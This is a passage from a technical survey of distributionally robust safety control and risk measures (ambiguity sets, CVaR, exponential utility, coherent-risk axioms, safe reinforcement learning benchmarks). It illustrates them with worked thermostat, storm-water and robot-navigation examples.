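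### An adversary who picks the distribution

Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, adds ambiguity sets to the safety recursion of Abate and colleagues. At each step the controller chooses an action u. An adversary sees u and chooses the distribution μ of the disturbance w from the ambiguity set D(t). With I(x) equal to 1 for safe states and 0 otherwise, the recursion is

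V(N, x) = I(x), and

V(t, x) = I(x) × the maximum over u of the minimum over μ in D(t) of E[V(t+1, f(x, u, w))].

This adversary chooses only the distribution from which the disturbance is randomly drawn, whereas the adversary of Ding and colleagues chose an action directly. V(0, x) is the highest safety probability that the controller can guarantee for every distribution in the set, even if the distribution changes from step to step.

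Yang proves that at least one optimal policy doesn't randomise and uses only the current state and the time. The proof assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, that the safe set and the action sets are compact, and that the ambiguity set is a countable union of compact sets. It also assumes that the available actions and the expected values satisfy continuity conditions.

The inner minimum ranges over infinitely many distributions. For moment sets with bounded disturbances, Yang replaces it with a dual problem that has finitely many unknowns and one constraint for each possible disturbance. The duality gap is zero, so the two problems have the same optimal value. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

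The earlier system with states A and B shows the effect of the adversary. Suppose the failure probabilities at B may be up to 0.05 higher than estimated, so push fails with probability up to 0.35 and hold with probability up to 0.25. With one step left at B, hold now guarantees a 0.75 probability of avoiding failure. With two steps left, the guaranteed probability at A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975. At B with two steps left, it is 0.65 for push and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for hold.

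| Steps left | A, estimated | A, guaranteed | B, estimated | B, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.686 | 0.634 |
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.746 | 0.562 | 0.502 |

Over two steps, both states meet a requirement of 0.7 under the estimates, but only A is guaranteed to meet it. The best actions stay the same because push and hold are equally uncertain. If the engineer knew hold's failure probability exactly but push's could be 0.10 higher than estimated, push would guarantee 0.60 over two steps and hold 0.64, so the controller should hold.

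Assuming that an adversary chooses the probabilities anew at every step can be too pessimistic if the true probability is unknown but fixed. Suppose a boat needs a west wind in the first step and an east wind in the second, and the probability of a west wind is some fixed number between 0.4 and 0.6. The boat succeeds with probability at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If an adversary could set the probability of a west wind to 0.4 in the first step and 0.6 in the second, the boat would succeed with probability only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

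### The thermostat test

Yang tested the method on a simulated air conditioner that had to keep a temperature between 19 and 22 degrees for 90 minutes, switching on or off every five minutes. To save energy, the controller stayed off whenever any action was certain to lead to a state with a safety probability of at least 0.95. Otherwise it took the safest action.

The true noise was uniformly distributed. One controller used the standard recursion with a bell-shaped distribution that had the same range and mean but half the variance. In 10,000 runs from a starting temperature of 21 degrees, it let the temperature leave the range 1,365 times, or in 13.65% of runs. The robust controller did so only 5 times. (The paper gives its safety probability as 0.995, but 5 failures in 10,000 runs is 0.9995.)

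The robust controller performed better with the wrong distribution, but the test doesn't show how much of the 13.65% came from that error. The energy-saving rule may also have contributed. Yang argues that the rule keeps the system in states with a safety probability of at least 0.95, but a random step can take it out of them. With two steps left, for example, A is safe with probability 0.98, but the system may move to B, where the best probability is 0.80. The rule also lets the controller accept a safety probability of 0.95 after good luck, which can lower the overall probability, as in the earlier replanning example. Running the standard controller with the correct distribution would have separated the two causes. Yang also doesn't report how much extra energy the robust controller used.

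### Learning the set from data

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds an interval MDP without a model of the system. The method needs only noisy records of transitions (state, input and next state) and an upper bound on how fast the next state changes with the current state and input. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for a probability. If 20 of 100 transitions end in a given cell, the 95% interval is from 0.127 to 0.292. If 2,000 of 10,000 do, it is from 0.192 to 0.208. All the intervals have to hold at once, so each one needs a higher confidence level than the model as a whole.

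The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β over the random draw of the data, the policy meets its requirement with probability at least ρ.

Intervals that include zero can make the guarantee useless. If the probability that a delivery vehicle leaves a lay-by is between 0 and 0.03, the adversary can choose 0 and keep the vehicle there forever. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that, with enough samples, the intervals no longer include zero.

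Intervals also discard information about groups of states. Suppose the probability that the next state is in one of two hazardous cells is always 0.1, but the split between them depends on the exact starting point. Each hazardous cell then has an interval from 0 to 0.1. If the intervals for the safe cells are wide enough, the adversary can assign 0.1 to each hazardous cell, for a total of 0.2. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) also limits the probabilities of groups of cells, which excludes such choices and gives a higher guaranteed probability for the same grid.

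Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, learn the transition probabilities with a kernel method, which estimates the next state's distribution from transitions that started nearby. Their ambiguity sets cover both the learning error and the gridding error. The method gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of success that hold with a chosen confidence, assuming that the kernel method can represent the true system. They tested it on a temperature-regulation benchmark.

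Gracia and colleagues used 100 million samples to reach 99.9% confidence with their route planner for a robot with four state variables. They learned the distribution of the robot's deviation from its planned route at 20 selected times. Because the feedback controller is stable, they could bound how much the distribution changes at other times, so the 99.9% applies to plans of any length.

In the narrowest passage, with normal noise, their best planner found a route in 97 of 100 attempts, while two planners based on moment sets never found one. The routes it found succeeded in 99% to 100% of simulated runs. The formal guarantee is much weaker over a whole run, because it limits the probability of a violation, apparently to 1%, at each time step separately.

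The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions, n. The radius typically shrinks like N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples (the paper prints the exponent as −n, which can't be right). Halving the radius therefore takes about 256 times as many samples in eight dimensions and about four times as many in two. For a drone with eight state variables, Gracia and colleagues learned two two-dimensional distributions, one for position and one for control effort.

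Once the ball is known, a controller can account for every distribution in it by sampling only from the central one. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) does this by counting near-failures as failures, with a margin large enough to cover the whole ball.

### Whether a worst-case mean is risk-neutral

The worst expectation over a set of distributions combines Wang and Chapman's risk-neutral and worst-case paradigms. It equals the ordinary mean when the set contains a single distribution, and the worst possible outcome when the set contains every distribution on a bounded range.

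Between these extremes, the worst-case mean can equal a risk-averse measure. The erratic valve policy spilled nothing in 90% of storms, 50 cubic metres in 9% and 550 in 1%. Suppose each of these probabilities might be up to ten times as large. In the worst case, 10% of storms spill 550 cubic metres and 90% spill 50, so the mean is 55 + 45 = 100. This equals the policy's CVaR for the worst tenth of storms under the original probabilities, and the two calculations give the same result for any cost distribution. The steady policy's worst-case mean is still 10, so a planner who minimises the worst-case mean prefers it, although the two policies have the same estimated mean.

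This planner ignores the spread of outcomes within each distribution, but she is averse to uncertainty about which distribution is right. That aversion makes her avoid policies with rare large losses, so calling her risk-neutral would be misleading.

### When the true distribution lies outside the set

A larger set is more likely to contain the true distribution, but it lowers the safety probability that the controller can guarantee. In the thermostat example, allowing a larger error in the mean also reduced the range of starting temperatures with any guarantee. In the example with 100 sampled positions, suppose the fifth and sixth nearest are 50 and 60 centimetres from the obstacle. Raising the radius from 1 to 2 centimetres then raises the worst-case collision probability from 4% to 5.8%, so a planner with a 5% limit has to find another route.

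*Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) chooses the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with at least a stated probability. Its bound on the cost and its limit on CVaR then hold with the same probability. Gracia and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, all earlier sampling-based planners with Wasserstein sets tuned the radius instead. A tuned radius may work well in tests, but it gives no stated probability that the ball contains the true distribution.

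If the true distribution is outside the set, the guarantee doesn't apply. Suppose the real failure probabilities at B are 0.10 above the estimates, while the set only allows for errors of up to 0.05. The best safety probability over two steps from B is then 0.60, below the guaranteed 0.65. The shortfall is small here because the error is small, but the guarantee doesn't limit the shortfall.

The stated confidence also matters when failures are meant to be rare. A certificate with 99.9% confidence can be wrong for 1 dataset in 1,000. If it certifies a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the chance that the certificate is wrong may be ten times that limit.

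The confidence also covers only sampling error, so it doesn't protect against distribution shift, a change in conditions after the engineer collects the data. Suppose she records a robot's position errors on a dry floor, and a wet floor later shifts every error by 2 centimetres. A ball with a radius of 5 centimetres around the true dry-floor distribution contains the new distribution, but one with a radius of 1 centimetre doesn't. Collecting more data on the dry floor shrinks the ball, which makes it more likely to exclude the new distribution. The engineer has to add an allowance for shift to the radius, and she can't determine the size of that allowance from the dry-floor data.

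*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) handles part of this problem with an adaptive controller that compensates for model errors during operation. This lets designers set the radius for model error in advance, without samples from the true distribution. The radius for the environment, such as moving obstacles, still comes from samples, so if the obstacles start moving differently, the true distribution could fall outside the set.

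## What a mean or a probability leaves out

Even an engineer who knows every probability exactly has to decide which number to compute from them. Critics of risk-neutral measures argue as follows:

1. Some harms are much worse than others, and a measure of risk should reflect this.
2. A probability of harm counts every harmful run equally, however bad it is.
3. An expected cost does count severity, but a small chance of grave harm can have the same expected cost as a large chance of mild harm.
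4. For a system that can do grave harm, therefore, neither number is enough.

Official definitions of risk have moved towards including consequences as well as probability. Smith and Chapman compare a 2007 standard for oxygen systems in spacecraft, which defines risk as the probability of loss or injury, with a 2018 risk management standard whose definition also includes consequences.

The second premise matters most when no policy can avoid harm altogether. If a storm is so heavy that the tanks overflow under every policy, the probability of an overflow is 1 for all of them, so it can't help an engineer choose between them. Wang and Chapman give the side effects of medicines as another example.

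The third premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose a mild policy costs 10 with probability 0.1, a grave policy costs 1,000 with probability 0.001, and both cost nothing otherwise.

| Measure | Mild policy | Grave policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Probability of harm | 10% | 0.1% | Grave |
| Average over the worst 10% of cases | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Average over the worst 1% of cases | 10 | 100 | Mild |
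| Worst case | 10 | 1,000 | Mild |

A planner who allows harm in at most 1% of runs has to reject the mild policy and accept the grave one. The two policies have the same mean cost and the same average cost over the worst tenth of cases. The average over the worst 1% is higher for the grave policy, because a tenth of those cases have a cost of 1,000.

### If the cost already measures the harm

The mean may still be the right measure in this example. If a cost of 1,000 stands for an outcome exactly 100 times as bad as a cost of 10, the two policies are equally good, because the worse outcome is a hundredth as likely. This follows from expected-utility theory, which Wang and Chapman trace to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. Under the theory, a person whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions ranks the gambles by the expectation of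 some function φ of the outcome. If the numbers in the table are volumes of sewage, the planner should convert them to harm with φ and then take the mean.

For a risk-averse planner, φ is convex, so each extra unit of cost adds at least as much harm as the one before. Squaring the costs gives an expected harm of 10 for the mild policy and 1,000 for the grave one. Raising them to the power 1.5 gives about 3.2 and 32. Taking square roots treats a large spill as less than proportionally bad. This gives about 0.32 and 0.03, which favours the grave policy.

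The choice of φ therefore determines the answer. Wang and Chapman describe φ as the subjective preferences of a decision-maker. That may be reasonable for the temperature of an office, where the people who set the preferences also feel the cold, but a delivery company that sets the cost of a collision is choosing on behalf of pedestrians. Smith and Chapman write that it can be hard to find one function that fits a person's preferences over all possible outcomes. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) warn that adjusting a cost function until the robot seems careful enough can become "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour.

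The reply also depends on how harm builds up over time. Suppose harm equals the square of the total volume spilled. Ten spills of 10 cubic metres then do as much harm as one of 100, which is 10,000 units. A planner who squares each spill and adds the results gets only 1,000 for the ten small spills. To get the right figure, she has to keep the running total in the state and square it at the end, which makes the computation much larger.

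### Exponential utility

One function avoids this problem. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, past costs multiply the score of every option by the same factor and don't affect the ranking. Dynamic programming therefore works on the original state. The exponential utility of a cost Z is

(1/k) × log E[e^(kZ)],

where a larger k means more aversion to risk. (Smith and Chapman write −θ/2 for k.) For small k it is close to the mean plus k/2 times the variance, so engineers often use it to trade one against the other.

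This approximation can fail badly. With k = 0.001, the mild policy scores 1.00 and the grave one 1.72. With k = 0.01, the scores are 1.05 and 314, but the approximation gives only 6 for the grave policy. An engineer who treated k as a weight on variance would therefore underestimate the grave policy's score by a factor of about 50.

Smith and Chapman found a related problem in two simulated systems, a thermostat and a pair of storm-water tanks connected by a pump. They computed policies for a range of values of k, which sets the aversion to risk, and ran each policy 10 million times from each chosen starting point. As intended, more aversion to risk sometimes reduced the variance while raising the mean. But when the tanks started at 2 and 5 feet, it raised both the mean and the variance of the overflow. The range of k that gives a trade-off depends on the system and its starting point, and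 an engineer doesn't know it in advance.

### Limits at several severities

An operator who doesn't want to assign a numerical value to each harm can set a separate probability limit for each level of severity. Suppose that at most 10% of runs may have any cost, and at most 0.05% may cost 100 or more. The mild policy meets both limits, and the grave policy exceeds the second. Each limit applies to the expectation of an indicator, so the problem is still a constrained MDP. If a limit applies to total cost, the state must again include the running total.

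These limits also bound the average cost of the worst runs if there is a largest possible cost. Suppose no run can cost more than 1,000. At most a twentieth of the worst 1% of runs cost 100 or more, and the rest cost less than 100, so the average across the worst 1% is at most 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 100 = 145. Further limits at costs between 100 and 1,000 would tighten this bound.

If costs have no upper bound, the highest threshold has the same weakness as a single probability, because it doesn't limit how far a cost can exceed it. A policy that costs a million with probability 0.0005 and otherwise nothing meets both limits, although its mean cost is 500. Majumdar and Pavone make the same point about value-at-risk, the smallest cost that a run exceeds with at most a stated probability. They compare a controller that costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to one that costs 1,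 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. The value-at-risk for a probability of 0.3 is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises value-at-risk chooses the second, despite its 0.2 probability of costing ten billion.

The limits for the gravest harms are usually the strictest, which makes them the hardest to check. Under the earlier rule for counting clean runs, it takes about 6,000 runs without such a harm to support a limit of 0.05%. The operator must also decide how likely each level of harm is allowed to be, which is much the same judgement as assigning it a cost.

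### Averaging over the worst cases

If α is the worst fraction of cases that CVaR averages over, its usual definition is

CVaR(Z) = the minimum over s of s + (1/α) × E[max(Z − s, 0)].

The number s is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds it. For α below 1, the minimum occurs when s is the value-at-risk. With α = 0.01, s is 10 for the mild policy, whose cost never exceeds 10, so its CVaR is 10. For the grave policy, s is 0, and the CVaR is 100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100.

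This form lets a planner minimise CVaR by solving a family of expected-cost problems, one for each threshold s. She wants the smallest value over both policies and thresholds, and she can minimise over them in either order. For a fixed s, she only has to find the policy that minimises the expectation of max(Z − s, 0), which is a risk-neutral problem.

Each of these problems depends on the total cost, so the state needs an extra variable y, the part of s that the run has not yet used. It starts at s and falls by the cost of each step. If the costs are non-negative, the recursion is

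J(N, x, y) = max(g(x) − y, 0), and

J(t, x, y) = the minimum over u of E[J(t+1, f(x, u, w), y − c(x, u))].

The lowest achievable CVaR from the initial state x is the minimum over s of s + J(0, x, s)/α. Since α doesn't appear in the recursion, the planner can compute J once and use it for every α. Smith and Chapman credit this method to Bäuerle and Ott.

The result can differ considerably from the risk-neutral plan. In the two-step example from the first section, the plan with the lowest mean keeps the release valve shut for one step, then opens it if the tank is still high. Its cost averages 3.6 over all cases and 11.6 over the worst fifth. Opening the valve at both steps raises the mean to 4.8 but lowers the average over the worst fifth to 8, the lowest possible.

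Minimising CVaR takes more computation because it requires an extra variable, y. For their two tanks, Smith and Chapman used 3,976 combinations of water levels and 491 values of y, or about 2 million points. Minimising CVaR took 136 hours on 30 processor cores, and minimising exponential utility took 10 minutes. They hadn't tried to make the code efficient, so better software would probably reduce both times, but the grid for CVaR would still be 491 times as large as the one for exponential utility. They conclude that the method requires too much computation to be practical for storm-water systems with more variables.

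A cheaper option is to limit the mean more strictly. For non-negative costs,

CVaR(Z) ≤ E[Z]/α.

A planner who needs the worst tenth of cases to average at most 25 can therefore require a mean of at most 2.5. The bound is exact for the grave policy, since 1/0.01 = 100. For the mild policy it also gives 100, which is ten times the true value, so limiting the mean this way can rule out policies whose worst cases are acceptable.

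Costs below the threshold don't affect CVaR, so a controller with s = 10 gains nothing by reducing a spill from 9 cubic metres to zero. Smith and Chapman also point out that the policy with the lowest CVaR for one α is often not the best for another. An operator who cares about both ordinary and extreme storms can minimise a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, but then has to choose the weight as well as α.

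### Axioms for a robot's risk

Another way to choose between these measures is to ask what any sensible measure should satisfy. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The deposit is the measured risk. They propose six axioms, adapted from finance:

- *Monotonicity*: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
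- *Translation invariance*: an extra cost that is certain raises the deposit by the same amount.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling all costs doubles the deposit.
- *Subadditivity*: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
- *Comonotone additivity*: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- *Law invariance*: robots with the same cost distribution need the same deposit.

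Several popular measures of risk fail basic requirements. The mean plus the variance, for example, breaks monotonicity, the requirement that a controller that never costs more than another should not be rated riskier. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four outcomes. The first never costs more than the second, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second.

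Value-at-risk isn't subadditive. If two robots each incur a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.006, independently of each other, the value-at-risk for a probability of 0.01 is 0 for each robot alone but 1,000 for the pair. Exponential utility isn't positively homogeneous, so changing the unit of cost can change the ranking of policies unless the engineer also rescales k. The probability that the cost is above zero isn't positively homogeneous either, because doubling every cost leaves that probability unchanged.

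The mean satisfies all six axioms, as do CVaR and the worst case. An agency that asked for a deposit of 1 for either the mild or the grave policy would break none of them, so the axioms don't support the severity objection to expected costs. Majumdar and Pavone also cite a theorem that every measure satisfying all six is a weighted average of CVaRs for different values of α, but the axioms don't determine the weights. The mean is the CVaR for α = 1, and weighting it equally with the CVaR of the worst 1% gives 5.5 for the mild policy and 50.5 for the grave one.

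The axioms also assume that costs are amounts of money. An agency then needs a price for an injury, which again raises the question of who sets it. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that the two axioms about combining costs suit every task. For example, a humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what their separate deposits would mean.

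### Inconsistency over time

The axioms apply to a single assessment, but a robot reassesses its risk as it goes. Suppose a storm-water operator requires the CVaR, here the average spill over the worst half of cases, to be at most 6. In an hour, the weather is equally likely to be calm or wet. If it is calm, the tank will spill 12 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, so the CVaR will be 6. If it is wet, the tank will certainly spill 6, so the CVaR will also be 6. The plan will be acceptable in an hour either way. At the start, however, the possible spills are 12 with probability 1/8, 6 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 3/8. The CVaR is then 7.5, so the operator has to reject the plan. This can't happen with a limit on expected cost, because the expected cost at the start is the average of the later ones, weighted by their probabilities.

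Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time. The robot computes the CVaR of the last step's cost, adds the cost of the step before, takes the CVaR of the result, and repeats this back to the first step. Its risk assessments are then consistent over time, and dynamic programming works on the original state.

But the resulting number is hard to interpret, as both they and Wang and Chapman acknowledge. Suppose a disaster costing 1,000 happens only if three faults occur in a row, each with probability 0.1. The disaster has probability 0.001, and the average cost over the worst tenth of cases is 10. Averaging over the worst tenth at each step instead gives 1,000, the same as the worst case, because the next fault makes up the whole of that tenth and so counts as certain.

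### Mean limits and tail limits on the same tasks

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning usually report only mean costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, also measured the tail of the cost distribution. They tested policies from five algorithms that limit mean cost, across three navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, and ran each policy 100 times. The budget was a cost of 25 per run. The table shows the results for PointGoal1, the task on which they tested all five algorithms.

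| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Over the three tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only Constrained Policy Optimization met the mean limit, and about 73% of its total cost came from the worst tenth of runs. The other policies broke the mean limit, so their results don't show that a policy can meet it and still have a bad tail.

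Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter limits on two tasks with many hazards. These included limits based on CVaR and a state that tracks the remaining budget. On PointGoal1, the return fell towards zero as they tightened the limits, but the average for the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

The result was the opposite in tasks where a simulated robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst initial tails, a CVaR-based method brought the tail within the budget and kept a good return, but so did Lagrangian methods with a lower budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. This explanation is plausible but not established, because each algorithm had at most four training runs per task.

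The success of lower budgets also shows why such comparisons are hard to interpret. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that an estimate of CVaR from a set of runs is never below their mean. With the same budget, a CVaR-based multiplier therefore rises at least as fast as a mean-based one, which makes the CVaR method stricter from the outset. A fairer test would lower the mean-limited method's budget until both methods had the same return, and then compare the tails.

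Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) compared seven methods on five tasks in *BCPPO*, with five training runs each. They designed the cost to spike occasionally, so that a policy could meet a limit on the mean and still have a bad tail. Their method limits the mean and adds a penalty where several learned cost estimates disagree. None of the other methods, three of which target the tail directly, had both a higher return and a lower CVaR than it on any task. Targeting the tail therefore gave no clear advantage, even with costs designed to spike.

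Average cost can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the tail. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trained mean-limited and CVaR-limited policies with the same algorithm. The constrained policy with the lowest average cost, 1.17, had a worse safety rate than one with an average cost of 1.52. The safety rate measured how well a policy coped with bounded errors in the robot's observations, and the average cost didn't reflect this.

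None of these measures can reflect how serious a violation is if the cost doesn't record it. In Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, every violation has a cost of 1, however serious it is, so CVaR measures how many violations the worst runs contain, not how hard the robot hits things. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) avoids this problem in the running tasks by applying CVaR to the robot's speed, so a large excess over the speed limit counts for more than a small one.
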